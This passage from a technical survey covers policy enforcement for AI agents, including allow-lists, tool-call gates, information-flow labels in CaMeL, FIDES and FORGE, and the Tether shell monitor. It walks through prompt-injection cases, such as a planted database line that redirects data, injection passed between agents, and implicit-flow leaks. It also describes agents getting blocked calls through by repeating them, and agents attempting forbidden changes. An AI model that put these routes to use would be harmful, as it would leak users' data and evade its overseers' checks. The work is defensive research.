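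The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, at rates of up to 79% depending on the category. With 12 rules covering 250 hazardous cases, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule dealt with 96 of the hazards by allowing the robot to pour liquids only onto listed objects such as houseplants. This rule is a small allow-list within a system that otherwise permits actions by default. In the third test, the driving software Apollo used rules from earlier work and obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios.

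Evaluating AgentSpec's predicates took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the household agent, whose runs lasted about 10 seconds. Waiting for a user's answer takes longer. Progent's main overhead is extra calls to a language model: one to write the policy, one after each tool call to decide whether the policy needs changing, and another to write any change.

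Progent can run inside the agent's software or as a proxy between a finished product and its external tools. The proxy requires no changes to the product's code, but it does not intercept calls to the product's built-in tools, so it provides complete mediation only if none of those tools need checking.

### When developers choose the attacks

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that searches tool calls for dangerous text. The gate extracts every string from a call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns for known attack techniques, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input. It then applies any policies the operator has added, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

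The gate stopped all 48 attacks in a suite that its developers assembled from published techniques. It also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

A suite like this can show that software works as designed. For example, the developers hid some payloads deep inside nested arguments, and the gate found those at depths of 9 and 20. It treated the call with a payload at depth 50 as suspicious because the nesting exceeded its limit of 32 levels. But the perfect score does not estimate what share of attacks the gate would stop in operation, because the same people chose both the attacks and the patterns. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping them all.

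The false-alarm rate has a similar weakness. All six false alarms were database queries that used the word OR to combine conditions, a pattern that resembles a common attack. The rate would be far higher than 1.2% for an agent that writes many such queries, and might be zero for one that never uses a database. Of the three figures, the delay is the most likely to hold in other settings, although Yuan and colleagues measured it on a local installation.

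The same caution applies to AgentSpec's perfect scores, because Wang and colleagues wrote their rules for the code and household agents from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks.

Text patterns also help little when the text of a call is harmless but the action is wrong. When an agent cancels a ticket against the airline's policy, for example, the call contains only ordinary text such as a booking number.

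### Blocking that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this kind of mistake in the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a non-refundable ticket, the tool returns a success message, but the task counts as a failure because the final database is wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent in this way, with no error message to prompt a correction.

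The experimenters added four gates that read the database before each change. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, one checks baggage charges, one rejects changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before changing it. When a gate rejects a change, it returns a reason, and the agent can then try something else.

Across 50 tasks with five runs each, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be chance.

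Blocking helped here because a wrong write made the task unrecoverable, while a rejected write left the database intact and the agent could try again. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The gated agents succeeded in 16 of 16 runs, and the ungated ones in at most 1 of 16. The gate checks the booking record, so it blocks the cancellation regardless of what the customer says.

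GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the experiment. A gate intervened in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, which shows that a much stronger model still attempted forbidden changes.

The gates failed in several ways:

- The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, judged by the benchmark's reference solutions. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks and produced nearly all the benefit.
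- In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept running into the same rejection and failed all five runs.
- With GPT-5.2, three tasks went worse when the gates intervened.
- In the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already enforce the policy, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%. This may be chance, but a bug in the gates had also blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted.

The gates also let a call through if their own code crashes. This avoids accidental blocks, but it violates Ferrando's condition that a gate's failure must block the action.

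The choice of tasks affected the result as much as it did in the AEGIS suite. On eight tasks selected because this kind of mistake was common in them, the gain was 30 percentage points instead of 12. The researchers also wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, so the size of the gain on new tasks is uncertain.

### Whether it helps to explain a refusal

Each rejection in the airline tests both prevented a change and told the agent what was wrong, and Reddy and colleagues note that they cannot separate the two effects. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests feedback more directly by comparing denials with and without it, for five models subject to formally verified rules. With feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 because agents repeated themselves less. The share of denied actions that agents later completed after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose only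 from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses rules about the order of calls in temporal logic. Before each call, its gate adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether the trace definitely breaks a rule. This lets it enforce rules such as "search before answering". The software checks liveness rules, such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation", after the run.

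The experiment had three settings. In the baseline, the agent runs freely. Under "block-and-warn", the gate blocks a violating call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. Under "soft-block", which is stricter despite its name, the run ends after three violations of the same rule. Seven models each did 360 runs per setting, on tasks that required between 2 and 50 calls in a set order. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, so breaking rules worth 10 points out of 50 gives a score of 0.8.

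| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the scores of five models and slightly lowered those of the two that had started highest. Ending the run gave a lower score than block-and-warn for every model except Qwen3.5-397B, and for three models it gave a lower score than no enforcement. A terminated agent cannot correct its mistake or complete the steps that the rules require later.

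Block-and-warn is not sound, since an agent can get a forbidden call through by insisting. Elkoussy and Perez found that agents rarely insisted, but an agent under an attacker's influence might. The tools in this benchmark only do arithmetic, so a violation harms nobody and an early stop leaves nothing half finished. In a real workflow, stopping an agent after it cancels a flight but before it books the replacement could be worse than the violation.

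A guard can also block legitimate calls. *TACT-Bench* (2026) reports on one that can hold a call until the agent completes a checklist step, such as obtaining explicit confirmation. In 1,242 harmless episodes, it blocked 175 legitimate calls that later went through and 147 that never did. Those 147 calls occurred in 101 episodes, 100 of which failed. Across all 1,242 episodes, failures rose from 91 without a guard to 174 with it.

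### What the agent does after a block

Recordings of an agent running without a gate cannot show how much a gate will have to block. Ray's Proposition 2, discussed earlier, illustrates this with two agents that differ only after a block. No statistical method can overcome this limit, because such recordings contain no blocks.

Ray also uses a small worked model to show that a gate can block fewer compliant calls at the same level of risk if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In the model, an agent's first call gets a high or low risk score. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second call, which always gets a low score. The second call is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high, but only 2% of the time if it was low. To keep the risk of an unsafe episode at 5%, a gate that records the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant calls per episode, compared with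 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for a gate with a single fixed threshold.

Ray then reran a live agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo with and without gates, for 949 episodes per condition. In each gate, a small language model scored the risk of every proposed tool call, and the gate blocked the call if the score reached a threshold.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
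|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. A judge that scored well on recorded text did not always make a good gate. Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges in the static tests, blocked 35% of calls in the bank at its strictest setting. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, a difference that could be chance, while task success fell from 41% to 33%.

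In a separate rerun of 389 episodes, Ray matched each gated episode with the ungated one for the same task and attack. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can lead the agent to take a different path on which the attack succeeds. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with the gate may instead reflect random variation, because the number of successful attacks on the ungated agent also changed between runs, from 45 to 38 on the same 389 combinations of task and attack.

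Small language models judged the calls, so these results concern feedback from blocking, not deterministic rules. A fixed rule would have blocked 78% of calls only if someone had written it that way, and it would never have allowed a call that it forbids. But after a fixed rule refuses a call, an agent may still repeat it, as in the airline task that failed five times, or try another harmful action that no rule covers.

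Blocking one call can affect how later calls are checked. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports that in one implementation of a guard called AttriGuard, an intervention could change whether the next privileged call received the ordinary audit. Complete mediation requires every call to be checked, including those after a block, so a test that ends at the first blocked call can miss such a gap.

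## Live benchmark runs that track where data came from

Permissions like Progent's depend on the call itself and on stored records, which is too little information for some rules. Suppose the assistant emails a summary to a supplier. The email is harmless if it summarises the public price list but a leak if it summarises the salary file, even though the tool and recipient are the same and the paraphrase may contain nothing a text filter would recognise. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an email is safe when its body depends only on a public document but unsafe when it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file.

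The two-state automaton for confidential files deals with this by blocking every external email after the first confidential read. A system that tracks individual pieces of data can be more selective.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data. The label has two parts. Confidentiality records who may read the data, and integrity records whether an outsider could have written or altered it. When software derives new data from old, the result gets the join of the old labels, which is the least restrictive label that respects all of them. In the scheme that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, a summary of two documents may go only to people who could read both, and it is untrusted if either document was:

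| Data | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Internal project plan | Ann, Bob, Carol | trusted |
| Email from a supplier | Bob, Carol, Dan | untrusted |
| Summary of both | Bob, Carol | untrusted |

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. The first permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. The second permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read all the data in it. The second rule limits what a message can disclose, but it does not stop an injection from triggering one.

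Some legitimate tasks break these rules. Publishing the total of a company's salary file requires declassification, which deliberately relaxes a confidentiality label. Other tasks, such as paying an invoice that came by email, require endorsement, which deliberately marks untrusted data as trusted. Both make an exception to the guarantee, so a person or a policy has to decide when to allow them.

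### Planning before reading

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models. A privileged model chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues turned this idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (released in 2025, published at the SaTML conference in 2026). CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a Python program.

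Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the request "Send a summary of all job applicant info to Julie on Slack." For a single CaMeL agent, the program would look roughly like this:

```
info    = query_sql("SELECT * FROM job_applicants_db")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this:", info)
send_slack_message(recipient="Julie", message=summary)
```

Suppose an applicant has added a line to the database asking the agent to email all the data to ruth@email.com. The run then goes as follows:

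1. The privileged model writes the program from the request and the tool descriptions. It has not seen the database.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the query and stores the result in `info`, with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the planted line. It may repeat the line in its summary or write a bad summary, but it cannot send an email, and the program contains no step that does.
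4. The interpreter gives `summary` the restrictions of `info`.
5. Before the Slack message goes out, the interpreter checks the policy. The name "Julie" comes from the user's request, so it is trusted. If Julie may read applicant data, the interpreter sends the message.

The fixed program stops the attacker from adding steps, and the policy check covers the data used in those steps. If the program had looked up Julie's address in the same database, the attacker could have redirected the message by editing the address. The interpreter can block such a call because the recipient came from an untrusted source.

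The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. A revision later in 2025 reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

Independent reruns show a much larger loss once the policy checks are on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 bank tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without them and 18 with them. The confidence intervals extend more than 20 percentage points in either direction, but the drop appeared with both models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a similar system in Haskell. On 21 Slack tasks, its successes fell from 15 to 8 when the policies were on, and CaMeL completed 7.

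Garby and colleagues also divided the 144 bank cases by what stops the attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so it should fail even without label checks. In the other 47, the program could carry out the attack. Even without policy checks, the agent resisted 138 of 141 attacks on those cases when running MiMo-v2.5 and all 141 when running GPT-5.2. On these fixed attacks, separating the plan from the data provided most of the protection, while the labels accounted for much of the lost utility. The checks matter more against an attacker who targets the data within a permitted step.

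The separation can also fail if the program is too flexible. In one bank task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policy checks, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the attacker's file could determine which tools the program called.

### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL comes with no proof that its labels capture every flow. Garby and colleagues show one they miss, using an old example from the 1970s. In outline, the program is:

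```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if account.balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("m@evil.com", "rich!")
```

CaMeL would block an email placed directly under the first condition, because the condition reads a secret. But here a high balance makes `tmp` false, so the program skips the assignment to `rich`. CaMeL adds a restriction to a variable only when the program changes it, so `rich` still counts as public and the email goes out. With a low balance, no email goes out, so the email's arrival reveals the secret.

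A second leak comes from the ordinary loop that restarts CaMeL after an error. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the interpreter does not track that dependence across attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore reveal the secret one bit at a time. These leaks are gaps in the guarantee more than practical attacks, because a privileged model that has read nothing untrusted is unlikely to write such programs.

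Garby and colleagues avoid such gaps with a small programming language in which every operation carries labels along. They proved noninterference and checked the proof in Lean, but it does not cover information leaked by whether a program finishes. *SPA* (2026) instead checks the plan before it runs, and gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that controls that branch or loop.

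CaMeL's protection also fails when agents pass text to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the job-applicant request to three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The orchestrator put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model treated the planted line as a trusted request and added an email to ruth@email.com, even though all three agents followed their own plans.

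The proposed repair sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with policy checks off and 949 attacked cases per model. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks cannot show whether the defence helps that model.

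On a second benchmark, which used industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Policy checks were off here too, so the drop came from agents having to write a program before seeing any data. Separate channels lowered success by another 3.2 points on average.

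### Hiding untrusted text in variables

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES as a component of Agent Framework.

The label of the conversation so far is the join of the labels of everything in it. In a basic version of this design, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the gate blocks all consequential actions. FIDES avoids this by checking each part of a tool result before the model sees it. If a part would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES fills in the content, with its label,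 when it makes the call.

This is enough to forward three emails without reading them. Other tasks depend on what the text says. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, creating a calendar event:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and their untrusted text goes into a variable.
2. A quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request. Its output format permits only yes or no.
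3. The agent looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable.
5. The agent passes that variable to the calendar tool.

At step 3, the main model sees a value that depends on untrusted text. FIDES can include the value's type in its label, so a policy may endorse a yes-or-no answer but not free text. An injection can still make the answer wrong, but it can influence the plan only through that one bit.

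#### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect on stored data of the steps in one run. If two data stores *d*₁ and *d*₂ contain the same public data but different secrets, then applying the same steps to both must leave their public data identical:

*d*₁ =ᴸ *d*₂ ⇒ *g*(*d*₁) =ᴸ *g*(*d*₂),

where =ᴸ means "has the same public data as".

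Unlike noninterference, this property does not cover what an outsider can infer from which steps the agent takes. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after any confidential read. The model also leaves out timing and message length.

The guarantee also requires that the initial labels are correct and that the system has a record of what data each tool may read and write. It assumes that user messages, system instructions and tool descriptions are trusted. The proof treats the language model as a deterministic function.

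#### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent, both running GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

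The simple average over the four environments is 84% for the unprotected agent, 42% for the basic agent with checks and 50% for FIDES with checks. Hiding text therefore recovers 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points, because o1 was better at working with variables. Both models are old, and current ones may do better.

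Performance suffers most on the bank and Slack tasks, partly because over 40% of them require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. The tests left out the restricted output formats, which might have helped with some of these tasks.

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either agent by Costa and colleagues' count. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three against FIDES, which they attribute to scoring errors or to actions the policy allowed.

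This result depended heavily on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A developer of a real product has no such list of attacks to work from. If a field is wrongly labeled as trusted, an injection there reaches the model as trusted text.

The agent also completed some tasks by luck. In one, the user asked it to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The descriptions of the transactions were hidden in variables, and the agent never looked at them. It decided that a large amount was suspicious, changed the password and got credit for the task.

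### A graph of what influenced each action

FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues' system, works with existing agents without reorganising how they plan. The first version of their paper came out in February 2026 as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph, and draws an edge from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A message from a language model gets an edge from every message in the model's context.

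Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document containing an injection, then reads a sensitive internal file and proposes an email to an outsider. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, the if-then language that Solko-Breslin and colleagues also use:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first line marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input. The second, which is recursive, also marks any event that depends on a tainted event, so it tracks influence through any number of steps, including messages between agents. Two similar rules define `HasSecret`. The last line blocks an external message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. In the example, the proposed email depends on both file reads, so FORGE blocks it.

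FORGE intercepts actions by wrapping the functions that several agent frameworks use to run tools, along with two common libraries for web requests. The wrapper holds each action until the graph contains everything that could have influenced it, then evaluates the rules. If a rule denies the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every action and the graph omits no relevant influence. An agent can bypass the wrappers by opening a raw network connection from its own code.

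The leak in the example happened in all five test runs when only a written instruction told the agent, GPT-4.1-mini, not to disclose data. It happened in none with FORGE, and the agent still completed a harmless email task every time. In a second test, a group of agents that assess drug side effects needed approval before querying a US government database. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. Their answers were correct in all 15 runs either way.

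FORGE also helped as an ordinary gate on customer-service rules. On τ²-bench, average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most on airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly. The airline gain is consistent with Reddy and colleagues' finding that blocking a wrong change can help an agent finish its task. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

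#### Checking arguments instead of the whole conversation

The most informative of Palumbo and colleagues' experiments compares two policies inside the same system. The first, FIDES's rules, blocks consequential actions once the conversation contains untrusted text. The second evaluates each argument separately. It checks whether the user requested this kind of action, and whether the destination came from the user or from records the operator maintains. After the agent has read an untrusted web page, the second policy still allows a payment to an account the user named.

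In these runs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With a filter that removes unneeded tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| With FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| With rules on each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

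The last column counts an attack as failed if FORGE blocked all of the attacker's calls. Checking arguments nearly doubled task success with no measurable loss of security.

The comparison is slightly unfair to FIDES because Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard agent, which reads tool results directly. The 33.2% figure therefore describes a setup closer to Costa and colleagues' basic agent with checks than to the complete FIDES system.

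Rules on arguments also take more care to write. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name appears only in a listing from a tool, so the policy finds the largest file in that listing and compares it with the agent's choice. This check alone would let the agent delete a second file after the first, because a new listing has a new largest file. It would also let the agent delete any file that is the only result of a search. A further rule blocks the deletion if any listing in the conversation has a different largest file.

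### When everything ends up restricted

A language model mixes everything in its context, and no one can yet reliably tell which inputs shaped which part of the output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls tracking labels through a model an open challenge. The safe assumption is that the output depends on every input, so the output has to carry all the inputs' labels.

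Restrictions accumulate over a long session, which researchers call label creep. If the assistant reads one file open to Ann, Bob and Carol, another open to Bob, Carol and Dan, and a third open to Carol and Dan, it can then write only to Carol. Reading one web page then makes the conversation untrusted as well. In *APPA* (2026), as in most such systems, ordinary updates can only make a session's label more restrictive. Label creep explains why the basic agent's success on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0% when Costa and colleagues turned on their checks.

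One response is to keep data out of the main conversation, as CaMeL and FIDES do. Zhou and colleagues let a separate subagent read the untrusted text and return a labelled result, which the main agent can pass on without opening. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent may use tools, but its own label limits what it can do after reading the text. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that varied the number, kinds and connections of agents. Some designs lost less utility than others, but design alone could not fully prevent the loss.

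Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. This replaces part of a firm guarantee with a statistical one. *Sightline* (2026) takes this approach with a calibrated threshold, much like the ones Ray uses for judges. With an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and wrongly dropped a label in 3.9% of episodes, within its target of 5%.

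*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with its own estimator, NeuroTaint, on 400 constructed scenarios. In 140 of these, the source did not influence the final action, but FIDES raised an alarm in 94 of them and NeuroTaint in one. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced the action only through the agent's choice of steps, while NeuroTaint missed three. Explicit secrecy does not cover this kind of flow. But NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where several sources covered overlapping topics, compared with nine for FIDES.

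*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using labels that record how much information an output carries about each input, and applying narrower restrictions to documents with a verified signature. It also suggests asking the user to approve exceptions, although users may approve requests without reading them if they are asked often.

The agent that Garby and colleagues built in their own language provides the best evidence for deliberate exceptions. Its model writes these exceptions, called endorsements, into the program before it sees any outside data, and tests the program in an artificial environment first. On the bank tasks, with label checks always on, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policy checks. Removing endorsements reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Across all three models, two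 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and both depended on an endorsement.

### Attacks within permitted flows

In both of those attacks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false bill. The program read the file and made the payment, as the user had asked. Without the endorsement, the gate would block the false bill, but also every genuine one. One of the successful attacks in the CaMeL paper was also of this kind, and Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded such attacks from those CaMeL is meant to stop.

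An attacker can also influence text without changing any action. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an instruction in an email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. In AgentDojo's travel section, one injection is meant to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. FORGE checks tool calls but not final answers, and every attack that still succeeded in the table above was of this type.

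Other attacks change a choice that the policy leaves open. In one, the user wants a hotel in Paris on certain dates and under a price limit, and the injection asks for the most expensive hotel on the same dates. The hotel is in a trusted catalogue, and the user asked for a booking. FORGE's rules do not compare prices, so the booking went through in a few runs without the repeated request.

Untrusted data can also affect which of the user's authorised steps the agent takes. In CaMeL, it can determine which branch of the program runs. In FIDES, a single yes-or-no answer based on it can determine whether the agent creates an event. Anyone who emails the user a false meeting request can therefore get a meeting added to the calendar.

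## Recorded coding sessions replayed against two kinds of monitor

Gates on tool calls work best when each tool does one known thing. A call to send_email sends an email, and its arguments include the recipient. Coding agents mostly work through a shell, which runs whatever command they type, so a single tool can do almost anything. The command `python build.py` identifies the script, but not the files it will read or the websites it will contact. Predicting these from the command is unreliable, and if the script uploads a confidential file, running it to find out will leak the file.

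Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities built Tether, a command-line monitor that runs each command where most of its effects can still be undone. Their November 2026 paper compares this formal monitor with a model-based one, Auto Mode, by replaying the same recorded coding sessions against both. Auto Mode uses a language model to approve or block the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

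### Running a command without committing to it

When the agent proposes a command, Tether does the following:

1. It places a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a scratch directory.
2. A tracing program called strace records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, read it, write to it or connect to another computer.
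3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
4. Tether translates the system calls into abstract actions such as "copy this file to that one", and the monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the labels.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

The file changes can wait until the command has finished. A network request usually can't, because the program needs the reply to continue, so Tether checks everything the command has done up to that point and then forwards or drops the request. If the command later does something forbidden, Tether can still discard the file changes, but it can't recall a request that the proxy has already forwarded.

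The hard part is the translation. Because Tether assumes that whatever a process writes may contain data from any file it has read, it keeps a list of those files for each process and passes the list on to any process that receives the output. The list largely determines which abstract action Tether infers:

| What the trace shows | Abstract action | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| A process has read a file and prints to the terminal | read | The agent's context takes on the file's label as well as its own |
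| A process has read one file and writes another | copy | The second file gets the label of the first |
| A process has read several files and writes another | concatenate | The new file gets the join of their labels |
| A process has read no files and writes one | write | The file takes on the context's label as well as its own |
| A process has read a file and sends data to a website | upload | None, but the policy can check the labels of the file and the context |

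The other six actions are creating files, deleting files, sending data that didn't come from a file, receiving data, downloading to a file and gaining administrator privileges.

The agent's context needs its own label because the model may use anything it has read when it writes a later command. Copying a file with `cp` doesn't change this label, because the file's contents never reach the model. This reduces label creep, so an agent can back up a confidential file and still upload public ones.

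Tracing every system call with strace is slow, and Sistla and colleagues report that it delayed their experiments. They suggest replacing it with eBPF, a Linux technology that runs small programs inside the kernel. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) uses eBPF to enforce rules about sequences of events. One rule kills a process that tries to start another program after it has read a private login key and connected to another machine. The compiler rejects any rule that would block an event that the kernel reports only after it has happened, which applies Basin and colleagues' distinction between controllable and observable actions. Galletta assumes that attackers do not try to evade the rules, whereas Sistla and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the policy.

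### The same upload, allowed and then denied

The earlier example of the overwritten report shows how these steps fit together. The company's server inventory is labelled Sensitive and the status report is labelled Public. The agent may read the inventory and may upload reports to GitHub, but the policy permits uploads of public files only. The agent proposes three commands:

| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
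|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report with `curl` | upload the report to GitHub | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report with `cp` | copy the inventory to the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report with `curl` | upload the report to GitHub | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

In the first step, `curl` opens the report, reads it, connects to GitHub and tries to send it. Tether infers an upload and finds that the report is public, so the proxy forwards the request. In the second step, `cp` opens both files, reads the inventory and writes to the report. No rule forbids this, so Tether applies the change and gives the report the inventory's label. Because of that label, Tether blocks the third command.

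The agent might also copy the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report. The label moves with each copy, so the same rule still blocks the upload, however many copies the agent makes. A different report, copied from a public template, can still be uploaded. Sistla and colleagues find that the policy language Cedar would allow both uploads of the report because it checks each request in isolation. They also find that Dogwood, which checks a log of past events, would need either a separate rule for each possible number of copies or a broad rule that also blocks the harmless report.

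### What Lean proves and what only tests support

Sistla and colleagues wrote the monitor and its policy language in Lean 4, so their theorems apply to the code that makes the decisions. They proved four properties that hold for every policy:

- If one rule denies an action, adding permissive rules cannot reverse the denial.
- If a policy requires a second policy, it denies everything the second one denies.
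- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action changes no labels or privileges.

None of this shows that a particular policy is any good. The policy for the replay has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions, which makes it easy to leave a gap. Sistla and colleagues therefore also proved seven invariants, which are statements that remain true whatever the agent does within the policy:

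1. Secret data never enters the agent's context.
2. The agent cannot gain administrator privileges after it has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data.
3. It cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
4. After it has seen such data, most of those exceptions no longer apply.
5. Secret data stays on the local network, and sensitive data goes no further than the application's own services.
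6. No data goes to a blocked host.
7. If the task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent contacts no others outside the local network and the application's services.

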